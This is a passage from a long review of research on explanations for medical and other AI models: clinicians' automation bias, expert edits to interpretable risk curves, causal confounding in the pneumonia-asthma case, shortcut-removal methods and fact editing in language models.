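Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that a written chain of thought invites people to defer to the model. Phrases about reconsidering the evidence make the model seem to think, and therefore seem able to make a judgment. People don't defer to everyone who can think, but if they also believe the model knows more than they do, they may replace their own weighing of the evidence with its reasons. They may also assume that a model that detects pneumonia well must be good at diagnosis in general.

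Lack and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an explanation contradicted known medical facts. Some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". Lack and colleagues also point out that a reader might accept a wrong answer even if the chain of thought was faithful. They recommend relying on clinical studies of whether the models help patients, and discouraging people from asking models for reasons.

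The paper reports no new experiment, and the radiologists' results do not clearly support its prediction. Seeing a chain of thought made the radiologists somewhat more willing to follow right answers but not noticeably more willing to follow wrong ones. Lack and colleagues cite dermatology experiments in which lay people were more prone to automation bias when they saw explanations, including some from language models, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Deference probably depends on how well the reader can judge the case without the model. An error that fits the training data could be harder to resist than GPT-4's ordinary mistakes, because the explanation could include a real pattern from the hospital's records.

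### False explanations and explanations made to look right

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model's answer is right but its explanation is false. Their model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the model's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. The explanation listed the features that had most influenced the recommended dose, individually or in pairs.

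| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the dose chosen by specialists | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Adding the explanation to the recommendation did not significantly improve accuracy. Junior clinicians were significantly more accurate with the recommendation and explanation than when they worked alone, but senior clinicians were not. Both groups became more confident.

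In a further test on ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the features and their supposed effects in the explanations but left the recommended doses unchanged. Experts checked that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and even reversed, and the effect was worst for junior clinicians.

This suggests that the clinicians were reacting to the content of the explanations and not just to their presence. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so we cannot tell how much the false explanations led clinicians to worse doses and how much they only made them less confident, which would have been a reasonable response.

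Three experts reviewed early versions of the genuine explanations, and He and colleagues turned the experts' objections into constraints on the explanation method. One constraint, for example, discouraged explanations in which a rise in blood glucose lowered the insulin dose. After these changes, the share of items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. This raises a different concern, because the constraints changed the explanations but not the dosing model. If someone applied such a constraint to the pneumonia model, the explanation could show asthma raising the risk while the model still lowered it, and a physician would have nothing to object to.

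### Giving people a way to override the model

A concept bottleneck model lets a doctor act on an explanation by overriding a concept, but most earlier tests only simulated the doctor. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had real people override the concepts.

In the first experiment, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology judged whether each of ten skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless growth. The model was right about seven. Seven participants made 93 overrides in total, only 14 of which changed the model's answer. Participants who used overrides were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not.

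The overrides mostly improved the accuracy of the list of concepts, but generally not of the model's answers. Furby and colleagues think this is because the model weighted the concepts differently from the doctors, so a doctor could correct a concept and still get a wrong answer.

Doctors agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time when they used overrides and 81.8% of the time when they did not. The researchers interpret this as better-placed trust, because 65.6% is closer to the model's actual accuracy of 70%. But a doctor can agree with 70% of a model's answers while accepting some incorrect answers and rejecting some correct ones. The doctors probably adjusted concepts most often when they already doubted the answer. Because every doctor saw the concepts, the experiment cannot show whether seeing them helped.

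The second experiment did include people who saw no explanation. Its 104 lay participants, most of them university staff or students, played blackjack with advice from either an accurate model or a less accurate one. Seeing concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, significantly improved their choices. Players who used overrides agreed with the model more often (86.7% versus 77.1% of the time) but did not choose significantly better moves.

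### Hiding answers that are likely to be wrong

If people have trouble rejecting wrong answers, software could hide those answers. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians, again using cases of respiratory failure. The clinicians decided on treatment for three patients without a model and then for six with one. One group saw all the model's predictions. In place of each wrong prediction, the other group saw a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The researchers identified the wrong predictions from the patients' known diagnoses. They also hid some right ones to make the system less perfect, and these made up about 11% of the hidden predictions.

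The table covers only the decisions for which the system would hide a prediction.

| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a hidden prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the disease. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient was healthy, or focused on the diagnoses still shown. The researchers note that missing a treatment may harm these patients more than giving an unnecessary one.

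Missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 points among the others. The prior users were also older on average and more likely to be physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

A hospital would not know in advance which answers were wrong, so it would probably have to hide the model's low-confidence answers. This would do little against errors that fit the training data. For example, a model can predict with high confidence that asthmatics are at low risk, because that prediction fits the records.

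### Which experts resist wrong advice

Other evidence about experts is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. In those four, experts worked on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine studies had similar conditions, and their evidence of bias was much weaker than that of the other six. Many of those six paid online workers to make decisions in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that these workers had little reason to check the advice.

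Lack of motivation cannot be the whole explanation, since the radiologists and hospital clinicians in the larger experiments were also doing familiar work. Experience does seem to help. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both conditions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage radiology residents on malignant cases but did not affect advanced residents who had completed training in breast imaging.

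These experts could see for themselves that the advice was wrong. An experienced doctor would probably reject a low risk score for a pneumonia patient with asthma for the same reason. But she might not question a score that the patient's history of chest pain had made too low, since she would have no strong expectation to compare it with.

Experience can also make people too resistant to AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looking for early cancer in the esophagus disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners were especially reluctant to trust it. A method that only makes doctors more skeptical would therefore cause some errors as well as prevent others.

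Explanations sometimes help people reject wrong answers. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes people who misread a radiology report the same way the AI did, then changed to the correct reading after they saw the explanation for the AI's mistake. According to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, explanations often increased clinicians' trust in good systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. Yet clinicians often could not tell a system's correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. Explanations may be more useful for deciding whether to trust a model in general than whether to trust a particular answer.

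The timing of the advice may also matter. Ziadeh and Knoche cite evidence that people rely on a model more appropriately if they form their own opinion first. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses only if doctors saw them before forming an opinion.

In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight sleep specialists mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings, sometimes with an AI's help from the start and sometimes using it to check their work afterward. As a later check, AI with explanations improved their detection of individual awakenings by about 30% more than AI without them. Using it this way also took longer, and most of the specialists preferred to have help from the start. The researchers measured performance against the clinical standard used to train the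 AI, so an answer that repeated an error in that standard would have counted as correct.

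## When the expert and the data disagree, who is right?

In the experiments in the previous section, the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could tell when a doctor was right to reject the model's answer. Hospitals usually don't have correct answers to check against. A physician's objection to a pattern in a model isn't enough to show that the pattern is wrong, because it comes from thousands of patients and she may be the one who is mistaken.

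### Two questions about the same patient

Sometimes both the expert and the data are right, because they describe different situations. The pneumonia model estimated asthmatics' risk under the care they were receiving, while the physicians were thinking of the risk those patients would face at home.

Let Y be 1 if a patient dies and 0 if the patient survives, and let Y_home be the value Y would take if the hospital sent that patient home, whatever the doctors would have chosen. The first quantity is P(Y = 1 | asthma), the share of asthmatics in the records who died. The second is P(Y_home = 1 | asthma), the share who would have died if the hospital had sent them all home. In the invented hospital of the first section, these are 2% and 30% for patients with asthma, and 12% and 15% for patients without it.

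We can't always get the second quantity by looking up patients who did go home. Suppose another hospital has 200 asthmatics with pneumonia, half of them mild cases and half severe. It sends home 40 of the mild cases, of whom 4 die, and 10 of the severe ones, of whom 5 die. The death rate among those sent home is 9/50, or 18%. But the doctors sent home mostly mild cases. If they had sent everyone home, we would expect 10% of the mild half and 50% of the severe half to die, which is 30% overall. In symbols, with s for severity:

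P(Y_home = 1 | asthma) = Σₛ P(Y = 1 | asthma, went home, s) × P(s | asthma)

This simple causal analysis assumes that the records include everything that affected both the doctors' choice and the patient's chances, which no one can confirm from the records alone. It also requires that doctors sent home some patients at each level of severity. The first hospital sent no asthmatics home, so no analysis of its records alone could produce the 30%.

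Editing the model doesn't produce it either. The table shows what happens to a model that uses only asthma.

| Invented figures | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Model as learned | 2% | 12% |
| Asthma term deleted | 10% | 10% |
| Asthma term reversed for asthmatics | 38% | 12% |
| Death rate if sent home | 30% | 15% |

Deleting the term gives everyone the average risk. Reversing it gives asthmatics 5.4 times the average odds of death, because the model had learned to divide the odds by 5.4. The result is fairly close to the 30% risk at home, but only by luck. If intensive care had worked less well and 10 asthmatics had died instead of 4, the same reversal would give 21%, with the risk at home unchanged. Neither edit corrects the figure for patients without asthma, which, as London argued, also reflects hospital care.

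A randomized trial could measure the risk of home treatment, but only for patients whose doctors are unsure where to treat them. Checking a model on outpatients is a weaker alternative. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* describes a rule derived from 14,199 hospital patients and then checked on a group that included outpatients. Seven of the 1,575 patients in that group's three lowest risk classes died. This is reassuring about those classes as a whole, but doctors had chosen whom to treat at home, so the result doesn't establish how the kinds of patients they usually admitted would do there.

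Wang and colleagues, who developed GAM Changer, accept that editing a model is no substitute for causal experiments. They write that "additional causal experiments and analysis are needed" to learn the true effect of age on pneumonia risk. They call setting the asthma term to zero a step in the right direction, but say that only further experiments can show whether the term needs more adjustment.

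### Accurate predictions that do harm

A model can predict outcomes accurately under current care and still harm patients when doctors act on it. Its accuracy may even improve as a result, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a medical center wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though they were the ones it was helping, because fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation.

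The following numbers are invented to fit the example.

| Invented figures | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumor, alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast tumor, alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the patients with a poor forecast now do worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after people start acting on its predictions. In their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when treatment effects were not extreme, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

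By contrast, sending the 200 asthmatics home in the invented hospital would lower the asthma rule's AUC from 0.59 to 0.39, because the patients it ranks as safest would start dying. But the AUC can also fall because a model helps patients. If a model directs an effective treatment to high-risk patients who previously got none, fewer of them die and its predictions look worse. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

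Checking calibration does not solve the problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either doctors treat the same patients as before, or they have changed treatment only for patients whose outcomes the treatment does not affect. The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that treated everyone or no one before it had the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly choose which caregivers get the model, and models that predict what would happen under each treatment.

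A doctor's experience can mislead her in the same way. An oncologist at the imaginary center would see patients with fast-growing tumors die early, as she expected, and would have no reason to doubt the policy. In practice, doctors use a prognostic tool called the Manchester score to avoid overtreating people with small cell lung cancer whose outlook is poor. If treatment would have helped some of those patients, doctors couldn't tell from the score's accuracy or their own memories. Experts often know things that the records leave out, but they learned much of what they know from patients treated according to existing beliefs.

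### When practice is at fault

A surprising curve can therefore expose a problem with the care itself. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) used GAMs to look for such cases in the old pneumonia data and in three sets of intensive-care records collected at one hospital over about three decades.

Lengerich and colleagues give the example of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A physician would expect more creatinine to mean more risk, and APACHE II, a standard score for how ill a patient is, is based on the same assumption. But in the newest records, the risk of death was highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. Use of continuous dialysis jumped at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. The researchers suggest that dialysis was protecting the patients with the highest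 levels, and that patients with somewhat lower levels might benefit from it too.

Sodium levels followed a similar pattern. Patients with dangerously high levels, above 155 mEq/L, died less often than patients at 145, the upper end of the healthy range. Doctors start giving more water and electrolytes at about 150. The pattern appeared in all three sets of records.

A physician using GAM Changer could edit both curves so that they keep rising. That might make the model safer for deciding who needs care, but it would also erase the evidence that some patients were getting too little care. Caruana and Mark Nunnally of NYU Langone Health worked on both GAM Changer, which lets experts remove such patterns as faults, and the study of thresholds, which treats them as clues.

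Some of the risk curves changed as care changed. In the oldest intensive-care records, risk rose steeply as blood urea nitrogen, another sign of kidney trouble, went from 20 to 35 mg/dL, but it rose much less in later records. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also smoothed out, although one at 80 remained. Better treatment is a plausible reason, but Lengerich and colleagues did not test whether moving a threshold saves lives, and they call for prospective studies. Some patients with very high creatinine may also have had kidney disease for years and be less acutely ill than their level would lead a doctor to expect.

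Doctors' thresholds may have little basis in physiology. According to *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, a published cutoff often just marks the middle of the group of patients researchers happened to study. A doctor who applies it may be treating people based on whether they are above or below that group's average.

### The asthma pattern may be partly real

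Even the standard example of an expert correcting the data is less clear than it seems. *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality* (Zein and Erzurum, 2017) compared 23,386 people with asthma to 203,603 without it, all hospitalized in the United States with pneumonia, a urinary tract infection or a skin infection. After adjustment for age, other diseases and similar factors, the people with asthma had 59% lower odds of death. Lengerich and colleagues estimated the reduction at 20% in the pneumonia records from the 1980s.

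The Pittsburgh physicians had attributed the pattern to early and intensive care. But the asthmatics in the newer data had 20% lower odds of going to intensive care, and they also did better with infections outside the lungs. Zein and Erzurum propose that asthma keeps parts of the immune system active, which helps the body clear an infection.

Their explanation is also a hypothesis. Earlier studies had linked asthma to a higher risk of serious infection. Hospitals may also admit asthmatics with milder infections, which would make asthma look protective among inpatients even if it had no effect. And we can't tell from practice in 2012 who went to intensive care in the 1980s.

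Research on Covid-19 gives some support from outside the hospital. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* combined Spanish studies, not all limited to hospital patients, and found that people with asthma had 22% lower odds of death, but found no clear difference among those under 60.

The physicians' judgment and the data may also reflect different patients. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* separates patients with stable asthma from those having an acute attack. Among intensive-care patients with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma had a 35% lower death rate over 28 days than those without asthma. Those having an attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care, although the estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 11.97). A yes-or-no feature for asthma combines the two groups.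 If the same holds for pneumonia, a model with one negative asthma term is wrong about patients having an attack, and an expert who makes the term positive makes the model wrong about patients with stable asthma.

The physicians' explanation of the pattern may therefore be incomplete, and a model could be partly right for a reason they had not considered. But this does not make it safe to send asthmatics home, since nearly all the evidence comes from people who were getting care.

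### Experts who disagree with each other

If the expert is the standard, the answer depends on which expert we ask. The Pittsburgh physicians saw asthma as a danger in pneumonia, while two Cleveland Clinic physicians expected it to protect against sepsis and looked for that effect.

In the pneumonia model, predicted risk jumps at age 86. Caruana and colleagues thought the jump might be an artifact of the model, or might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realizing it. The physicians and researchers who later used GAM Changer smoothed the jump so that patients aged 81 to 86 would not miss care. That may be sensible for triage. But if doctors were giving the oldest patients worse care, the jump was evidence of it, and a hospital that saw only the edited curve would not know to investigate.

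The data scientists who tested GAM Changer on loans had similar disagreements. One thought it made sense for people with no debt to get a lower score, but raised the score anyway because other features, such as the number of open accounts, would already capture their inexperience. He also worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". The CoExplain study gives some reason for concern, since its users often preferred their own logic to a more accurate guideline.

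### Why a cautious edit may still be justified

The physicians who edited the pneumonia model wanted strong evidence before letting it rate people over 100 as lower risk, because denying care to someone who needs it is worse than giving care to someone who does not. They did not claim to know the true risk for these patients, and their argument can justify an edit even if the expert is probably wrong.

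In the invented hospital, 2% of asthmatics die in intensive care. Suppose a doctor thinks that 30% would die at home if asthma is dangerous and 3% if it is protective, and she gives the first possibility a probability of w. Sending 100 asthmatics home would then cause 28w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 27w extra deaths on average. The hospital is short of beds, so keeping them would mean sending home 100 patients without asthma, which would cause 3 extra deaths. Keeping the asthmatics is better if 1 + 27w is more than 3, or w is above about 7%. The doctor should therefore keep them even if she is 90% sure that the data are right.

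The result depends on what happens to the other patients. If sending them home caused 10 extra deaths per 100 instead of 3, she would need to be at least 33% sure that asthma is dangerous. When beds are limited, an edit that is cautious for one group takes care away from another, and an expert looking at a single curve may overlook the second group.

Whether it is safer to raise or lower a doubtful risk estimate also depends on the disease. False alarms were less dangerous than missed cases for sepsis, but Wang and colleagues point out that the reverse is true in prostate cancer screening, so an editor there might lower the estimate.

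An expert can justify an action by showing that one mistake is worse than another, but that doesn't make the edited number true. An edited curve mixes an estimate of risk with a judgment about which mistakes are worse, and someone who later used the model to forecast deaths couldn't separate them. It may be better to leave the estimate alone and add a separate rule, such as admitting all asthmatics whatever their score. On the pneumonia project, Ambrosino and colleagues kept the two apart by giving the learning program different penalties for different mistakes. But even a heavy penalty for missed deaths would not have protected asthmatics, because the data contained few deaths among them, and someone would still have needed a reason from outside the data to suspect that pattern.

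### Telling an error from a discovery

An expert can look for the cause of a surprising pattern before she edits it. Caruana and colleagues list five possible causes: overfitting, correlation with another feature, interaction with another feature, correlation or interaction with something the records don't include, and a real effect in the world. Overfitting is the easiest to check. If a stretch of the curve is based on few patients and has wide error bars, as with the drop in risk after age 100, the pattern may be noise. Retraining the model on a different sample would show whether the pattern persists.

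The shape of the curve is another clue. Suppose the risk without treatment is 5% per unit of some substance in the blood, and treatment holds the risk at 15% at every level. Treatment is worthwhile above level 3. If doctors wait until level 5, the risk in the records climbs to almost 25%, then drops suddenly to 15%. If they follow the threshold only loosely, the drop is gradual and the curve forms a hump. Biology rarely changes abruptly at a round number, so a jump there suggests a human rule. A valley, with low risk in the middle and higher risk on both sides, is usually the healthy range.

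Lengerich and colleagues turned these signs into tests that software can run. The software tests a jump by replacing it with a short straight line and measuring how much worse the model then explains who died. It looks for a hump by searching for the point where the slope changes from rising to falling. It repeats the analysis on 100 resamples of the data to measure how stable the result is.

A suspicious shape in a risk curve still needs an explanation, and treatment records can help provide one. If a treatment becomes more common where the risk falls, as dialysis does at high creatinine, the treatment may be causing the drop. An expert can also compare periods or hospitals where care differs. A pattern caused by treatment should weaken where patients don't get that treatment, while a biological one should persist.

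She can then test her own explanation in the same way. If early care explains the low death rate among asthmatics, they should have gone to intensive care more often than other patients with equally severe pneumonia. This comparison would be the most useful place to start, because a yes-or-no feature like asthma has no jumps or humps to examine. If asthmatics did not get more care, the physicians would need another explanation for the low death rate, but they would still not know how many asthmatics would die at home.

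## Does a correction remove the fault without causing others?

Even when an expert correctly identifies an error, deleting the feature behind it may not remove the error, because another feature can carry the same information. In the invented hospital, 2% of asthmatics and 12% of other patients die. Suppose the records also show that 180 of the 200 asthmatics use an inhaler, as do 20 of the 800 other patients.

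If the hospital deletes the asthma feature and retrains the model, the model can predict from inhaler use instead. Among the 200 inhaler users, we would expect 180 × 2% + 20 × 12% = 6 deaths, or 3%. Nine in ten asthmatics therefore still look very safe to send home. The AUC falls only from 0.59 to 0.58.

Editing the trained model by hand, without retraining, can work better, but the result depends on how training divided the effect between the two features. In the table, "neutralized" means the editor gives asthmatics the same value for the asthma term as everyone else.

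| Invented figures | Predicted risk for an asthmatic with an inhaler |
|---|---|
| Model as learned | 2% |
| Asthma feature deleted, model retrained | 3% |
| Asthma term neutralized, but the inhaler term holds half the effect | 5% |
| Asthma term neutralized, and it held the whole effect | 12% |
| Death rate if sent home | 30% |

A physician who can read every term may also spot the inhaler term. A neural network has no such term to look up, so researchers have to test whether a correction worked.

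### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built a set of pictures with two shortcuts to see what happens when someone corrects only one. The task was to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The researchers pasted each car onto a city or country background and put an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures.

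They then tried Group DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to whichever group of examples the model handles worst. It needs group labels. The table shows how many points lower the model's accuracy was on unusual pictures than on the usual mix.

| | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Group DRO with labels for the background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
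| Group DRO with labels for both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With labels for the background alone, the model relied less on the background and more than twice as much on the object. An expert who had noticed only the reliance on the background, and checked only that afterward, would have concluded that the correction worked.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many of its pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test picture lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training meant to reduce reliance on texture increased the watermark's effect on carton recognition from 30 to 36 points. This increase is weak evidence by itself because the test has only 50 pictures of cartons, but several other methods also reduced one shortcut and strengthened another.

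In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) explains the effect with a simple model in which each feature adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. In this invented example, a city car gets 4 points for its shape. The background adds or subtracts 2 points, and the object adds or subtracts 5. The model answers correctly if the total is above zero.

| City car with | Model uses both shortcuts | Model ignores the background | Model ignores the object |
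|---|---|---|---|
| City background, city object | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Country background, city object | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| City background, country object | 1 | −1 | 6 |
| Country background, country object | −3 | −1 | 2 |

In the third row, the city background had been helping to outweigh the cow, so the model gets that picture wrong once it ignores backgrounds. Removing the object's influence instead corrects every row, although the background still influences the model. Alavi proves that in this kind of model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group but can lower it on others. The proof also shows that a correction need not remove every shortcut, as long as the real feature outweighs all the remaining ones together.

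The proof assumes that the shortcuts occur independently of one another, which will often be untrue in hospital data. Still, experiments with neural networks showed the predicted pattern, and the figures for the cars fit it too. Group DRO with background labels improved accuracy where both the background and the object were unusual, but reduced it where only the object was unusual.

### Correcting a model with few counterexamples

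*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), an early comparison of correction methods, tested several forms of explanatory interactive learning and reported that all of them improved both the models' accuracy and their explanations.

Delzer and Bender chose harder conditions in 2026, with little data and very strong shortcuts. They used five sets of images:

- artificial squares, where the brightness of the background was the shortcut
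- smiling and unsmiling faces, with a watermark that was usually bolder on the smiling ones
- blond and non-blond people, where the shortcut was gender
- tissue samples with and without breast cancer, from two hospitals whose images differed in color
- ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, where the shortcut was size

They made two versions of each of the first four sets. Every version had 800 training images and 200 for choosing settings. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agreed with the label 98% of the time, so each of the two groups that broke the pattern had eight training images. In the asymmetric version, only one group was that rare. The follicle images came with a natural shortcut, and the researchers left them as they were.

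The comparison covered three methods based on explanations (Projective ClArC, Right Reason ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation) and two that are not (Group DRO and deep feature reweighting). Deep feature reweighting retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group where it was least accurate, with true group labels supplied to the methods that need them.

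| Accuracy on the worst-served group (%) | Uncorrected | Reweighting | Group DRO | Projective ClArC | Right Reason ClArC | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 2 | 5 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 88 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7 | 34 | 5 | 28 | 33 | 51 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38 | 36 | 39 | 39 | 56 | 52 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 9 | 23 | 54 | 63 | 69 | 46 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 42 | 61 | 76 | 65 | 55 | 36 |
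| Follicles | 48 | 71 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Average of all nine sets | 22 | 36 | 48 | 48 | 61 | 63 |

Most corrections helped, and the explanation-based methods generally did better than the others. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender helped invent, had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets. But even the best methods had an average error rate of more than a third on the group where they did worst.

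Some corrections did harm. On the asymmetric tissue images, the counterfactual method lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42% to 36%. Delzer and Bender examined the altered images it produced and could not tell what had gone wrong, partly because judging such images takes a pathologist's knowledge. On the symmetric squares, Group DRO helped the rare groups but made the model less accurate on some common images.

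Four of the five methods needed group labels, and SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, rarely supplied good ones. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine sets, even though the researchers knew which shortcut to look for, and they mostly had to draw the clusters by hand. SpRAy assigned 30 of the symmetric face images to the rare group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only 20% belonged there. With those labels, Right Reason ClArC's accuracy on the worst group fell from 33% to 13%. In the hair-color images, SpRAy tended to group people by background color, which may have been a second shortcut that nobody had planted.

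The researchers also had trouble choosing settings, because only two of the 200 images set aside for this came from each rare group. A badly corrected model that classifies about 40% of a rare group correctly would have a 16% chance of getting both images right. If someone tries 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right by luck is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or 97%. For Right Reason ClArC on the faces, the search had produced a good model from the poor labels, but the procedure chose another model that scored better on the mislabeled images.

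### Mistakes in the corrections themselves

In the counterfactual method, a person is supposed to judge whether an altered image still shows what the original did. Delzer and Bender replaced this person with a second neural network that they had trained on balanced data. A hospital with enough balanced data to train such a network could use it in place of the faulty one. The experiments tested the method with a consistent and well-informed judge, but a pathologist looking at slightly odd, computer-generated images of tissue may be less reliable.

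Alavi calculated how many mistaken judgments a correction can tolerate. The mistake in question is accepting an altered image under its old label when the alteration has removed what the label describes, as when a radiologist confirms pneumonia in an X-ray from which the software has erased the opacity. If one shortcut remains uncorrected, the share of such mistakes must stay below

(p − q) / (2p − 1)

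where p is how often the real feature agrees with the label and q is how often the remaining shortcut does. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.80, the limit is 0.15 / 0.90, or about 17%. If no shortcut remains, q becomes 0.5, the level of chance, and the limit rises to 50%.

These limits are generous, but they apply only when the remaining shortcut sometimes fails in the training data. If it never does, a single mistake can be too many. In one of Alavi's simulations, one wrongly accepted example among 1,000 reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero once the model had learned to fit it. A penalty on large weights made the model more tolerant of such mistakes. Alavi also recommends checking a random sample of the accepted images. If a radiologist checks 100 and finds no mistake, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% are wrong.

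Real experts made the corrections in only a few of the studies described so far, such as the ones on GAM Changer, RuleEdit and sugar beet leaves. In the experiments with cars, the researchers who made the pictures also provided the labels.

### What an edit to a language model should change

In an image classifier, a correction should stop the model from using some feature. People usually edit a language model to change its answer to a particular question, and it is less obvious which other answers should change too. Suppose someone edits a model to say that Paris is in Italy, a false statement of the kind researchers often use in tests. The model should give the new answer to reworded versions of the question and still say that Marseille is in France.

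In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) score both requirements from 0 to 1. Let p be the probability that the model gives the new answer, "Italy", before the edit, and p′ the probability afterward.

rewrite score = (p′ − p) / (1 − p)

neighborhood score = 1 − |p′ − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|)

The rewrite score is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved. The paraphrase score uses the same formula on reworded questions. The neighborhood score uses questions about similar subjects, such as Marseille, where any change is a fault and lowers the score. If the probability of "Italy" starts at 1% for all three questions and rises to 95% for Paris, 60% for the reworded question and 20% for Marseille, the three scores are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.81.

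Hase and colleagues used these scores to test an assumption behind ROME, the method that changes a single fact by altering one layer. ROME's developers had traced where a model recalls facts and used the results to choose which layer to edit. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work better at a layer where tracing finds more information about that fact.

The researchers checked this for 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. At ROME's usual layer, stronger tracing results went with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked well at nearly every layer they tried, including layers where the fact did not seem to be stored.

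This is a problem for the idea that experts can correct a large model by finding and changing the part that produces an error, but it doesn't rule the idea out. Marks and colleagues repaired their profession classifier by removing the internal features they had found, and what holds for editing a fact about Paris may not hold for removing a tendency to use gender. Still, it favors one part of Barez's plan, in which software would try several ways of making an edit and compare the results, over relying on an explanation to decide where to edit.

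### When nobody can say what should follow

Correcting one of a model's answers often means others should change too, and sometimes no one knows how. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. The edit is consistent with both being American, both being Canadian, or both coming from somewhere else. Without a right answer, no one can score the edited model's output on Obama's nationality.

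An expert's objection is often a denial, which usually leaves many possibilities open. For example, a physician who says that asthma does not make pneumonia less dangerous has not said how dangerous pneumonia is for patients with asthma, or whether the model's predictions for patients with bronchitis should also change.

An expert may know whether a model should raise or lower a probability without knowing by how much. For example, if biologists discover that a new species is a vertebrate, a model should revise the probability that it is venomous, but specialists could reasonably disagree about the new figure.

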